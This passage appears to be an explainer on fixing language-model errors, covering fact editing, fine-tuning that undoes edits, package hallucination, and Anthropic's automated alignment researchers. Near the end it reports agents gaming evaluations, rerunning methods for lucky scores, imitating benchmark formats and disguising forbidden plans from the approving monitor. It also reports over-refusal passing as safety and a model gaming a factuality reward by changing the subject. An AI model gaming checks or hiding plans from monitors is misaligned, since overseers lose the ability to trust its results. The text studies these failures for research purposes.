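To see what C does, suppose that keys have only two components, whose average squares in ordinary text are 4 and 1. Let k* be (1, 1) and let another fact have the key (1, 0). The other fact would receive s = 1/2 of the change without C, but receives 0.25/1.25 = 1/5 with it. The formula concentrates the change in directions where other facts' keys are usually small, but it can't protect a fact whose key closely resembles k*.

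### Editing thousands of facts

Separate edits to the same matrix can interfere with each other. MEMIT, a 2023 successor to ROME, therefore calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers. For each layer it looks for a change Δ that minimises

Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the edited facts, where mᵢ is the output required for fact i. The second covers a sample of facts to preserve, whose outputs Δ should not change. The number λ sets the weight given to preservation.

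MEMIT allows some damage to preserved facts if this makes the edits fit better. AlphaEdit (2025) restricts Δ to directions in which the preserved keys have almost no component, called a null space, so that Δkⱼ is approximately zero for every preserved key. In the two-component example, if every preserved key lay along the first component, AlphaEdit could change only how W acts on the second.

### Edits that ignore the word "not"

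Standard tests check whether an edited model gives the new answer, but rarely whether it also gives that answer when it shouldn't. Liu and colleagues tested nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They edited 2,000 facts per dataset, then added "not" to the prompts. If a model edited to give Danielle Darrieux's mother language as English also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", it has probably linked her name to the word without learning how the two are related.

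They also reversed the test, making "is not English" the edit and asking the ordinary question. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the edited word after MEMIT's edits. The first column of figures should be high and the other two low.

| Dataset | Ordinary edit, ordinary question | Ordinary edit, question with "not" | Edit with "not", ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
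| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every method collapses on every dataset. In the last row, however, the model rarely gave the edited word when the question contained "not", which doesn't fit that claim. Some of the other failures may come from the models rather than the edits, since language models can also mishandle "not" with facts learned in ordinary training.

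In another test that avoids this problem, they asked Qwen2.5-7B whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. After MEMIT's edits on Multi-CounterFact, the model completed 93.4% of the original prompts with the new answer but judged only 37.3% of the matching statements correctly. A developer who tested only the original prompts would have concluded that the repair worked.

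### The old fact is still there

An edit can also change a model's answer without removing the old one. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, edited three models with ROME and MEMIT, then looked for weights in an edited layer that would undo the edits if set to zero. For each combination of model and method, they trained a single mask, which selects the weights to set to zero, on thousands of edits at once.

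The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights. On edits not used in training, the masked model ranked its old answer above the new one in 68% to 82% of cases, compared with at most 7.2% before masking. A mask only deletes weights and contains no facts about these edits, so the old answers must have survived elsewhere in the model.

The researchers then examined how the edits had worked in two of the models. The edited layer produced an exaggerated signal, and later layers attended to it too strongly. After ROME's edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answers an average probability of 0.87, whereas the original model had given its own answers only 0.045. The edits had overridden the old facts without erasing them, so if someone corrected a drug dose this way, the wrong figure could reappear.

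Holmov and colleagues believe that this also explains why facts that depend on an edited one often fail to change. Suppose a developer edits a model to name Rishi Sunak as prime minister. When asked who is married to the prime minister, the model may still name the previous prime minister's spouse. But erasing the old prime minister's name might not fix this, because the model may have learned who the prime minister's spouse is as a separate fact. The edit request doesn't mention the spouse, so the developer would have to work out which other facts follow from the correction and request those edits too.

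### What later training does to an edit

Developers often fine-tune a model after correcting it, for example to adapt it to a new product. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits survive fine-tuning. They edited up to 10,000 facts in each of several models, then trained them on other material, such as commonsense questions. Some runs updated every weight, while others used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices.

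Most edits became less reliable after fine-tuning. After AlphaEdit had changed 1,000 facts in Llama 2 7B, the model gave the new answer 93.2% of the time. This fell to 50.5% after LoRA training on commonsense questions and to 24.4% after full fine-tuning. But the effect varied widely. For MEMIT's 1,000 edits to GPT-J, the success rate fell only from 99.1% to 98.7% after full fine-tuning, and in GPT-2 XL it rose slightly.

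Cheng and colleagues suggest that the way AlphaEdit protects existing facts may make its edits fragile. The method stores new edits in directions that the model's other knowledge hardly uses, so further training can overwrite the edits without making the model worse at its new task. These experiments used old models, but developers of newer ones also need to keep a list of past corrections and test them again after each round of training.

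### Newer editors

*ALOE*, by Li, Xu and Xu (2026), separates what an edit changes from when it applies. Each edit has an address, which is compared with the model's internal state, and a direction in which to change the output. The layer computes

output = Wh + Ug(h)

where h is the incoming list of numbers, the columns of U hold the changes, and g(h) holds one gate per edit. A gate opens when h resembles its edit's address and otherwise stays at exactly zero. Training uses rewordings of each request, which should open the gate, and other questions about the same person, which shouldn't.

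ALOE made between 839 and 1,301 edits in each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Efficacy was at least 95.5% and locality at least 98.1% on every combination of model and dataset. Generalisation was only 22% to 47%, because the gates seldom opened for reworded prompts. For CounterFact edits in one model, the average gate value was 0.86 for the original prompts and 0.06 for reworded ones. AlphaEdit generalised much better on Llama 3.1 (80% to 90%), but its locality on that model was only 33% to 58%.

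ALOE's advantage is hard to measure because older editors' scores depend heavily on the setup. MEMIT had an efficacy of 5.6% on CounterFact in Li and colleagues' test with Llama 2, but 98.2% in the negation study, which used a newer Llama and an improved version of MEMIT that protected earlier edits. Li and colleagues did not test negated questions or later fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether ALOE avoids those problems.

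*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, by Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), describes CoT2Edit, a system that keeps corrections in a searchable store and trains the model to reason from whichever one it retrieves. The training examples include questions that take several steps to answer. A language model wrote many of them, and a program discarded those whose answers didn't match Wikipedia's data.

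Fu and colleagues report 89% success on reworded questions with 20,000 to 30,000 stored facts. Later fine-tuning can't erase a correction from the store, but it could make the model less likely to use it. This matters because giving a model the right information doesn't guarantee a right answer. In Song and colleagues' search for knowledge gaps, GPT-4o was given the relevant text for the questions it had missed and still got most of them wrong. CoT2Edit resembles the "notebook" that Mitchell described, since it trains the model to use corrections rather than writing the corrections themselves into the weights.

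### Does it help to know where the error is?

ROME searches for the place where a model stores a fact, but that place may not be the best one to edit. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that they could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones causal tracing identified. The tracing results barely helped predict which layer would work best. Holmov and colleagues' results suggest this may be because a signal that overpowers the old fact doesn't have to start where the model stores it.

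*IRepair*, by Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025), uses another way to choose where to intervene, and applies it to a behaviour instead of a single fact. They wanted to stop small models from continuing prompts with toxic text. Their data consisted of prompts with a toxic and a harmless continuation for each. For every block, which is one layer's attention and feed-forward components together, they calculated

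sensitivity = ‖∇L‖

where L measures how unlikely the model finds the toxic continuation, and ∇L shows how L would change if each weight in the block changed slightly. IRepair trains only the most sensitive block to produce the harmless continuation, then chooses again at the next training step.

The table shows averages over three models with 0.8 to 1.6 billion parameters. Lower is better in both columns. Perplexity measures how well the repaired model still predicts ordinary text. DPO is a standard method that trains a whole model to prefer good responses to bad ones.

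| Repair | Toxicity (0–100) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 17.1 |
| DPO on the whole model | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| IRepair | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| IRepair with a penalty for changing ordinary text | 4.9 | 19.0 |
| The same most sensitive block throughout | 40.9 | 18.0 |
| The least sensitive block at each step | 41.1 | 19.2 |

Finding the most sensitive block once and training only that block achieved very little. Choosing the block again at each step worked much better, perhaps because errors shift during training, but also because IRepair could then change many blocks over the run. The least sensitive block is an easy baseline to beat because, by definition, it has little influence on toxic text, so a randomly chosen block would have been a fairer comparison.

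Imtiaz and colleagues didn't need experts, because software could score toxicity and the paired examples already existed. To correct wrong medical advice, a developer would have to obtain both paired examples and a reliable way to score the results.

### Training for a diagnosed gap

If a model repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, teaching it the missing skill may work better than editing each answer. Li and Hu (2025), in *KSOD*, used stronger models to identify the missing skill. They picked four examples in which a model had to join sentences into one text but had left out connecting words such as "so that" and "while". They gave the inputs, faulty outputs and correct answers to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and both identified trouble with the logical relations between sentences.

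Li and Hu then used a program to label an existing collection of sentences by the relation they expressed, and trained a LoRA addition on 20,000 of them. Before using the addition, they tried to confirm that the model had lacked the skill. They reasoned that the addition's internal activations should form clusters matching the labels only if it had learned something new. They measured the clustering with the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones.

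For relations between sentences, it was 0.042 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.023 in Qwen2.5 7B. For sentiment, which the models had presumably mastered, it was 0.010 and 0.003. The difference is in the expected direction, but all four values indicate heavily overlapping clusters. Li and Hu tested the method on only four kinds of knowledge, which is too few to establish a reliable threshold.

The repair raised Llama's score for joining sentences slightly, from 43.9 to 45.1, and Qwen's from 43.4 to 43.8, with little change on general tests. A second addition, trained to classify grammatical errors instead of to close the diagnosed gap, raised Qwen's score slightly more, to 44.0. The results therefore don't show that the improvement depended on the diagnosis, though the diagnosis may still have been right.

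### Rewarding answers that a program can check

KSOD and IRepair both need examples of the right output. Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model to revise its answers. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to tell whether an output is right, such as an outside check.

Fu and colleagues used a version called group relative policy optimisation, which compares attempts at the same question. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, its advantage is

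Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times, and a program scores the two correct answers 1 and the rest 0. The scores have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives about +1.73 for a correct attempt and about −0.58 for a wrong one. Training then raises the probability of the text in the correct attempts and lowers that of the text in the others.

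If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of eight. Reinforcement learning is therefore good at making a model more reliable at things it already sometimes gets right, but it is slow at teaching a fact the model doesn't know, such as someone's date of birth, because the model would first have to guess it.

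Training also reproduces any fault in the reward, as it did with OpenAI's goblins. If a program's tests accept a function that always returns the first number in a list, the model may learn to write such functions. Before using a check as a reward, a developer needs to ask which unwanted outputs would also earn a high score.

### Correcting invented software packages

Programmers often ask a model which packages, or ready-made pieces of software, to use for a task. Sometimes the model names one that doesn't exist. An attacker can then register a harmful package under that name and wait for people to install it. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to stop three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from inventing packages. They checked package names against PyPI, the public register of Python packages.

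The researchers asked each model for packages five times per prompt and looked up every name. They counted a name as real if PyPI had listed a release of it before the model's knowledge cutoff. This also excluded harmful packages that attackers had registered more recently. They kept only prompts for which at least three of the five answers contained an invented name, and used 50 of these for each edit and hundreds of others for testing.

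The correction targets came from the model's own answers. One prompt asked for packages to work with tools from ECMWF, a European weather forecasting centre. Llama 3.1 named some real packages, including cffi and iris, and some invented ones, including ecmwfr and pyeawr. The edit request listed the real names as answers to encourage and the invented names as answers to suppress. This required no human-written reference answer, but nobody checked whether the real packages suited the task.

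The editor, BOUND, first finds the five weight matrices that most affect the model's preference for invented package names over real ones. It then adds a small LoRA correction to each. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while discouraging other changes to the model's output. Locating the matrices and training the corrections took less than two minutes on average. The table shows the share of named packages that were invented, averaged over the three models, on prompts not used to make the edits.

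| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| Writing installation commands | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| Writing a program | 26.2% | 22.8% |

The correction worked best on the task it was trained for and carried over only weakly to writing programs. All the test prompts had already caused problems, so invented names should be rarer in ordinary use.

BOUND also tested localisation more fairly than IRepair did. When the researchers added the corrections to randomly chosen matrices, 21.5% of the packages the model recommended were invented, compared with 15.1% on the same sample of prompts when they used the matrices that localisation had selected. Localisation helped, but most of the improvement came from the training.

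Some other methods reduced the errors by making the model useless. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, Llama 3.1 wrote installation commands with no invented packages, but almost none of its answers contained a real package. BOUND mostly avoided this problem. On unseen requests for recommendations, the share of answers with at least one real package rose for two models and fell from 79.9% to 74.3% for Qwen3.

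To check whether the edits had damaged other abilities, the researchers tested the edited models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The share solved at the first attempt fell by about 1.4 percentage points in two models and rose by 0.6 in the third. These changes are small, but HumanEval covers only programming, so it wouldn't reveal damage to the models' knowledge of history or medicine.

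Instead of editing the model, a developer with access to PyPI could filter its answers by deleting every unregistered package name. This would remove all nonexistent packages from a list of recommendations, whereas 15.3% of the packages named by the edited models still did not exist. Deletion works less well inside a program, where the rest of the code may depend on the deleted package. Editing also helps when people run an open model on their own computers without this filter.

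Neither approach addresses whether a package suits the task. Liu and colleagues measured how many packages were invented, how many answers contained an invented package, and how many contained a real one. A model that answered every request with NumPy, a popular package for numerical work, would score perfectly on all three measures.

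## Can the whole cycle run without experts?

Liu and colleagues corrected invented package names without asking an expert to mark any answers, but they still had to design the correction method, run it and compare it with others. AI agents called automated researchers do this kind of work, proposing and testing training methods without step-by-step human direction. Anthropic published two experiments with such agents in 2026.

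### Learning from a weaker teacher

The first experiment imitated a situation in which a model is better at a task than the people who check it. A weak model played the part of the checker and judged which of two chat responses was better. The agents had to find a way to train a stronger model on these unreliable judgements, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, call an open research problem. The score was

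(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the stronger model's accuracy after training, and "ceiling" is the best accuracy the stronger model could reach. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80%, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

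The best method didn't always transfer. It scored 0.94 on checking mathematics but only 0.47 on reviewing code. The agents had developed it on two small Qwen models, and when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the improvement was 0.5 points and not statistically significant. Anthropic measured the effect on Sonnet 4 in only one simple way, so a different test might have found a larger improvement. But Anthropic acknowledged that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with. The agents also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation.

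### A team of agents and a hidden test

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten problems instead of one. An alignment failure is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers want, such as deception or flattery. The first version, from August 2026, was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to describe and measure. The main results did not change.

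For each failure, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks and a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that did badly on them. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel until the scores stopped rising or 48 hours had passed.

In each round, an agent read the guide and the results so far, chose a method and described it in a short paper. It couldn't change the paper later, so it couldn't invent a rationale to suit the result. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a powerful AI processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see.

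The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions. For each failure, the researchers also held out one more benchmark and stored it under a user account that the agents had no permission to read.

Before each training run, a monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or took training examples from Claude or another larger model. Without this rule, an agent could have trained the small model to imitate Claude. That might have worked well, but developers couldn't repair the strongest available model this way, because there would be no better model to imitate.

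### How the agents kept score

The score for one benchmark is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that training closes:

c = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

On one hallucination benchmark, Llama 3.2 3B started at 0.577. A method that raised its score to 0.746 would close 40% of the gap to a perfect score of 1 (0.169 of 0.423).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. To calculate it for three benchmarks, multiply the shares and take the cube root. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of the gaps, then

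(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43

which is lower than the ordinary average of 0.5. If the last share were zero, the geometric mean would also be zero. An agent therefore can't get a good score by perfecting the model on one benchmark and ignoring another.

This makes the overall score a strict measure, but it can obscure large differences between benchmarks. The best method for sycophancy closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but its overall score was only 26%. This implies that it closed less than 10% of the gap on the third.

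### What the agents achieved

The table shows the best overall score for each failure, among methods that passed a check for damage to the model's other abilities.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it "knows" to be false when under pressure | 82% |
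| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source doesn't support | 40% |
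| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Most of these ten are unwanted behaviours, and "hallucination" here means an unsupported claim. None is a gap in the model's knowledge or a mistake in its reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether agents could repair a model that has learned a wrong drug dose.

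The methods also suggest that the agents were mostly bringing out abilities the models already had. About 74% of the methods used training examples that the small model had written itself. In the deception tests, for example, Gemma 2 2B could name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but might say Sydney if the prompt offered it a tip for a pleasing answer or included a passage containing that mistake. The best repair trained the model on the answers it gave when asked plainly.

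That repair used pairs of prompts that were identical except for one planted statement, which was true in one and false in the other. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. If the training had included only false statements, the model might have learned to contradict everything.

The training objective mattered more than the choice of examples, at least for sycophancy. When the researchers restricted the agents to ordinary fine-tuning, the best methods closed 4.5% of the gap if the agents could construct examples freely and 6.0% if they used existing public data. Allowing one more technique, which trains the model to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%. Unrestricted agents closed 26.4% of the gap. Their best method shifted the frozen copy's activations away from a "sycophantic" direction, which gave the model better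 answers to learn from. Each condition had only one run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

### Did the repairs hold up elsewhere?

The method at the top of each leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers also applied one of the leading methods for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and it still helped. This is more encouraging than the earlier result on Sonnet 4, although the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters.

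They then audited the repaired models with Petri. The models behaved better than the originals on almost every failure, whether the simulated conversations had one, three or five turns. A Claude model both conducted and scored these conversations, so some of its blind spots could affect the whole test. But the agents hadn't tuned their methods to Petri, and the conversations used new scenarios.

For two failures, Chen and colleagues also tested lower-ranked methods from the leaderboard. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is better.

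| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| The winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods from the middle of the run did about as well in conversation as the winning methods. The later hours of work therefore raised the benchmark scores without clearly improving the behaviour the benchmarks are meant to represent. Eight methods are too few to show whether this is generally true, and the small models may have had little room left to improve.

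Using several benchmarks was essential. When the researchers scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%. Three larger teams, each working on one jailbreak benchmark, all raised their scores on it, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average on benchmarks they hadn't used.

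### What the repairs cost

A method failed the capability check if the trained model scored lower than the original on a test of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores didn't overlap. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so these intervals are wide, and a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass.

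The winning methods stayed within this limit, some only narrowly. All ten lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The reward-hacking repair, which had the best score in the main table, also lowered the school mathematics score by 10 points. Chance could partly explain any one of these drops, but it is unlikely to have lowered the instruction score in all ten cases. The claim in the August abstract that the agents improved safety "while preserving general capability" was changed to "largely preserving" in the revised version.

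A model can also seem safer because it refuses more requests. In a further experiment, teams of 12 agents spent a week trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once in GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, this time optimising Petri scores directly. The researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original did. On a scale where 100 would be perfect, the best accepted version of GLM scored 21.6, while one rejected version scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too many harmless requests.

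If the researchers had not thought to add that check, the agents could have delivered a model with more than twice the safety score that was much less helpful. Both teams found acceptable versions that improved all ten behaviours. But the agents were optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the results, so this is weaker evidence of a general repair than success on a hidden benchmark would be.

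### Did the agents beat human researchers?

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The team implemented the ideas faithfully and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

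On deception, the agents' winning method in the main run closed 82% of the gap, and the highest-scoring human idea closed 68%. Both used the same basic approach, training the model on its own honest answers. Anthropic's summary reports a wider difference, 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans, because the first figure is an average of the winning methods from several runs and the second is an average of all six human ideas.

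The human researchers had a serious disadvantage because they submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents saw every score and could try again. The score is a geometric mean, so it falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, and someone who can see which benchmark failed may be able to fix the problem on the next attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The revised abstract describes the human methods as "one-shot", and the paper doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison.

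The agents' figure is also too high because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the true value. An error of that size couldn't explain the gaps on most failures, but it could account for much of the 14-point lead on deception.

The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, which suggests that their advantage came from trying many methods rather than from having better ideas at the start. Trying many methods is also cheap. At about $4 an hour for each agent, excluding the cost of the processors, a team of five costs $960 for 48 hours, while one researcher costs $1,200 for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

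Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents either. In 30 runs, the agents began with a human researcher's proposal, which they could later abandon. They did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. In another test, five agents each started with a different human idea. The team began with a wider range of methods, but it converged on similar ones within about 20 attempts and didn't end with better results.

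The agents in these tests relied heavily on published human research, so the tests don't show that agents can do without it. Every run began with a survey of published work, and for sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published technique. A type of error that no one has published research on would be a harder test.

### Agents that cheat

After the runs, a Claude model read all 1,601 records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. It confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents wrote training examples that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved the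 code. (Some cases fell into more than one category.)

None of the 39 became a winning method. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The safeguards therefore seem to have protected the main results from the cheating that the monitor found. Researchers can also guard against lucky scores by retesting the leading methods on fresh questions, as in the held-out test.

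The true rate could be higher, because the 2.4% includes only cheating that a Claude model recognised. Models from one company tend to share errors, and here the reviewer was the same model that ran the agents. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8's attempts at misbehaviour still tend to appear in its reasoning, so the company is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them. It adds that this might not hold for future models.

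### Repairing a stronger model

Most of the study used a strong model to repair much weaker ones. Developers of the most advanced models have no stronger model to use, so they need a weaker model that can repair a stronger one. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by one general index. The early version had some training in good behaviour but had not been through most of Anthropic's usual process.

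Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. It could choose the examples but not the training method. Training on the best set, about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public data, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, after full training, had closed 72%.

That is a striking result for so little data, but the comparison favors Sonnet 5. It was optimizing the same score that the researchers used for the comparison, and they report the best of its attempts. Anthropic's full training also has to cover far more than ten failures, so its claim that the agent's solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure compares a narrow repair with a much broader one. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. It might not, since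 even ordinary fine-tuning can undo edits to a model.

### When no benchmark can mark the work

An agent can use a benchmark to check whether its repair has worked, but much research has no such test. For example, someone may need to decide whether a model that behaves well in every available test would still do so with far more power. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) criticises a plan to hand this kind of work to agents step by step. Agents would assemble the evidence that each new generation of agents is safe, and would take over primary responsibility once they outperformed people at all the relevant tasks.

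Bowkis and colleagues argue that automating alignment research could convince researchers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. An online summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explains that the uncertainties in different studies are correlated because the studies rely on the same assumptions and methods, the agents that produce them share weights and training data, and the people who check them share biases.

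Suppose ten studies each find a model safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. Someone who overlooked the shared assumption would be far too confident, and reading any single study more closely might not reveal the problem.

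Human researchers also make errors of this kind, as Bowkis and colleagues accept, so the argument isn't a reason to trust human research without question. It also doesn't establish how often automated research would go wrong. Its strongest point is that outperforming people on tasks with a clear score is little evidence of how well a system will do on tasks where people can't tell a good result from a bad one.

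Chen and colleagues cite this argument and reply that their task is safer because benchmarks determine whether a repair works. In the August version, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided this, but in the revision they refer to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The revised wording is more accurate, since fallible people chose the benchmarks and language models score some of them. An error in choosing the benchmarks would affect all 150 methods.

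Researchers at Arcadia Impact met several of these difficulties in three case studies of agents doing alignment research, which they describe in their post *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often misunderstood what had happened. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly, and the researchers couldn't easily predict when. The scores often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve, and the agents often misunderstood the task's intent.

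Three case studies can't show how common these problems are. Anthropic's setup addresses some of them by requiring its agents to explain each method in a readable paper and using a monitor to check that the explanation matched the code. But if reading one paper took ten minutes, reading all 1,601 would take about 267 hours, or more than six working weeks. People would read only the papers on the winning methods and rely on other models to check the rest.

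### The parts that people still did

In Anthropic's second experiment, people largely determined what counted as an error, although agents did most of the correcting.

| Stage | What people did | What agents and software did |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Named the ten failures and chose benchmarks that reveal them | Ran the benchmarks |
| Characterisation | Defined each failure as a specific behaviour | Surveyed research on its causes |
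| Correction | Set the rules and the training budget | Proposed, ran and compared the methods |
| Verification | Chose the hidden benchmarks and the capability tests | Scored the models and held the Petri conversations |

People also had to check that the benchmarks were sound. For each candidate, the researchers read about 25 questions and 25 of the model's responses. They confirmed that the official answers were right, that the benchmark didn't duplicate another, and that bad responses showed the intended failure rather than a misunderstanding of the task. This takes much less work than marking every answer, and it can guide thousands of automatic scores.

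Reading a random sample of 25 questions is also a fairly weak check. If a benchmark had the same share of faulty questions as MMLU, an estimated 6.49%, the sample would contain none of them about 19% of the time. For a medical benchmark, the reader would have to know enough medicine to notice a wrong answer.

Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. Without a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, so researching them would allow far fewer experiments than half-hour training runs do. As future work, Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast a new system's failures from those of its predecessors, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full test.

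## How can we tell that a repair worked, and what must experts still do?

Suppose a developer repairs a model that recommended ten times the right dose of a drug, and the model now gives the right dose. The developer still has to show that the repair removed related errors, left the model's other abilities intact and will survive later changes.

| What the developer needs to show | A test for the drug dose | What a pass can hide |
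|---|---|---|
| The error is gone | Ask the original question many times | The model has learned one sentence by heart |
| Related errors are gone | Reword the question, change the units, ask about similar drugs | The test questions resemble the training examples |
| Nothing else broke | Give the old and new models the same unrelated questions | Damage in a subject outside the test |
| The effect lasts | Repeat the tests after each round of training | A new error that the old tests don't cover |

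Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a repair worked. If the repaired model passes 100 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

Edits can damage unrelated answers, and small losses are hard to measure. Suppose the original and edited models each get about 80% of general questions right. If they answer different sets of 300 questions, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of about 6.4 percentage points. If they answer the same 300, and only 12 answers change from right to wrong or the reverse, the margin is about 2.3 points. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends such paired comparisons because they cancel the noise that both models share. A person can also read the 12 changed answers, which may reveal a dangerous mistake that doesn't show in the average.

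### When the detector becomes the target

If a detector was used to train the repair, its output is poor evidence that the repair worked. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers in every 1,000, and a detector flags 80 of them. The developer trains the model to avoid flags, and the model learns to answer 40 of the 80 correctly and to word the other 40 so that the detector misses the mistake. The detector now flags nothing, although 60 answers are still wrong. Its recall has fallen from 80% to zero, and the developer can't see this from the detector's output.

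Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, observed a similar problem when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to make fewer false claims in long answers. They used VeriScore, the claim checker that succeeded SAFE, as a reward. If an answer makes T claims and the checker supports F of them, the full reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights of detail and preference are λ and μ.

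When the reward counts only accuracy, an answer with 10 supported claims out of 10 earns 0.91, while one with 40 out of 50 earns 0.78. Setting λ to 0.1 raises both rewards to about 1.15, which reduces the incentive to leave things out. But a model can still earn a high reward by changing the subject. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

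The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no difference.

| What the reward included | Claims supported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 50.0% |
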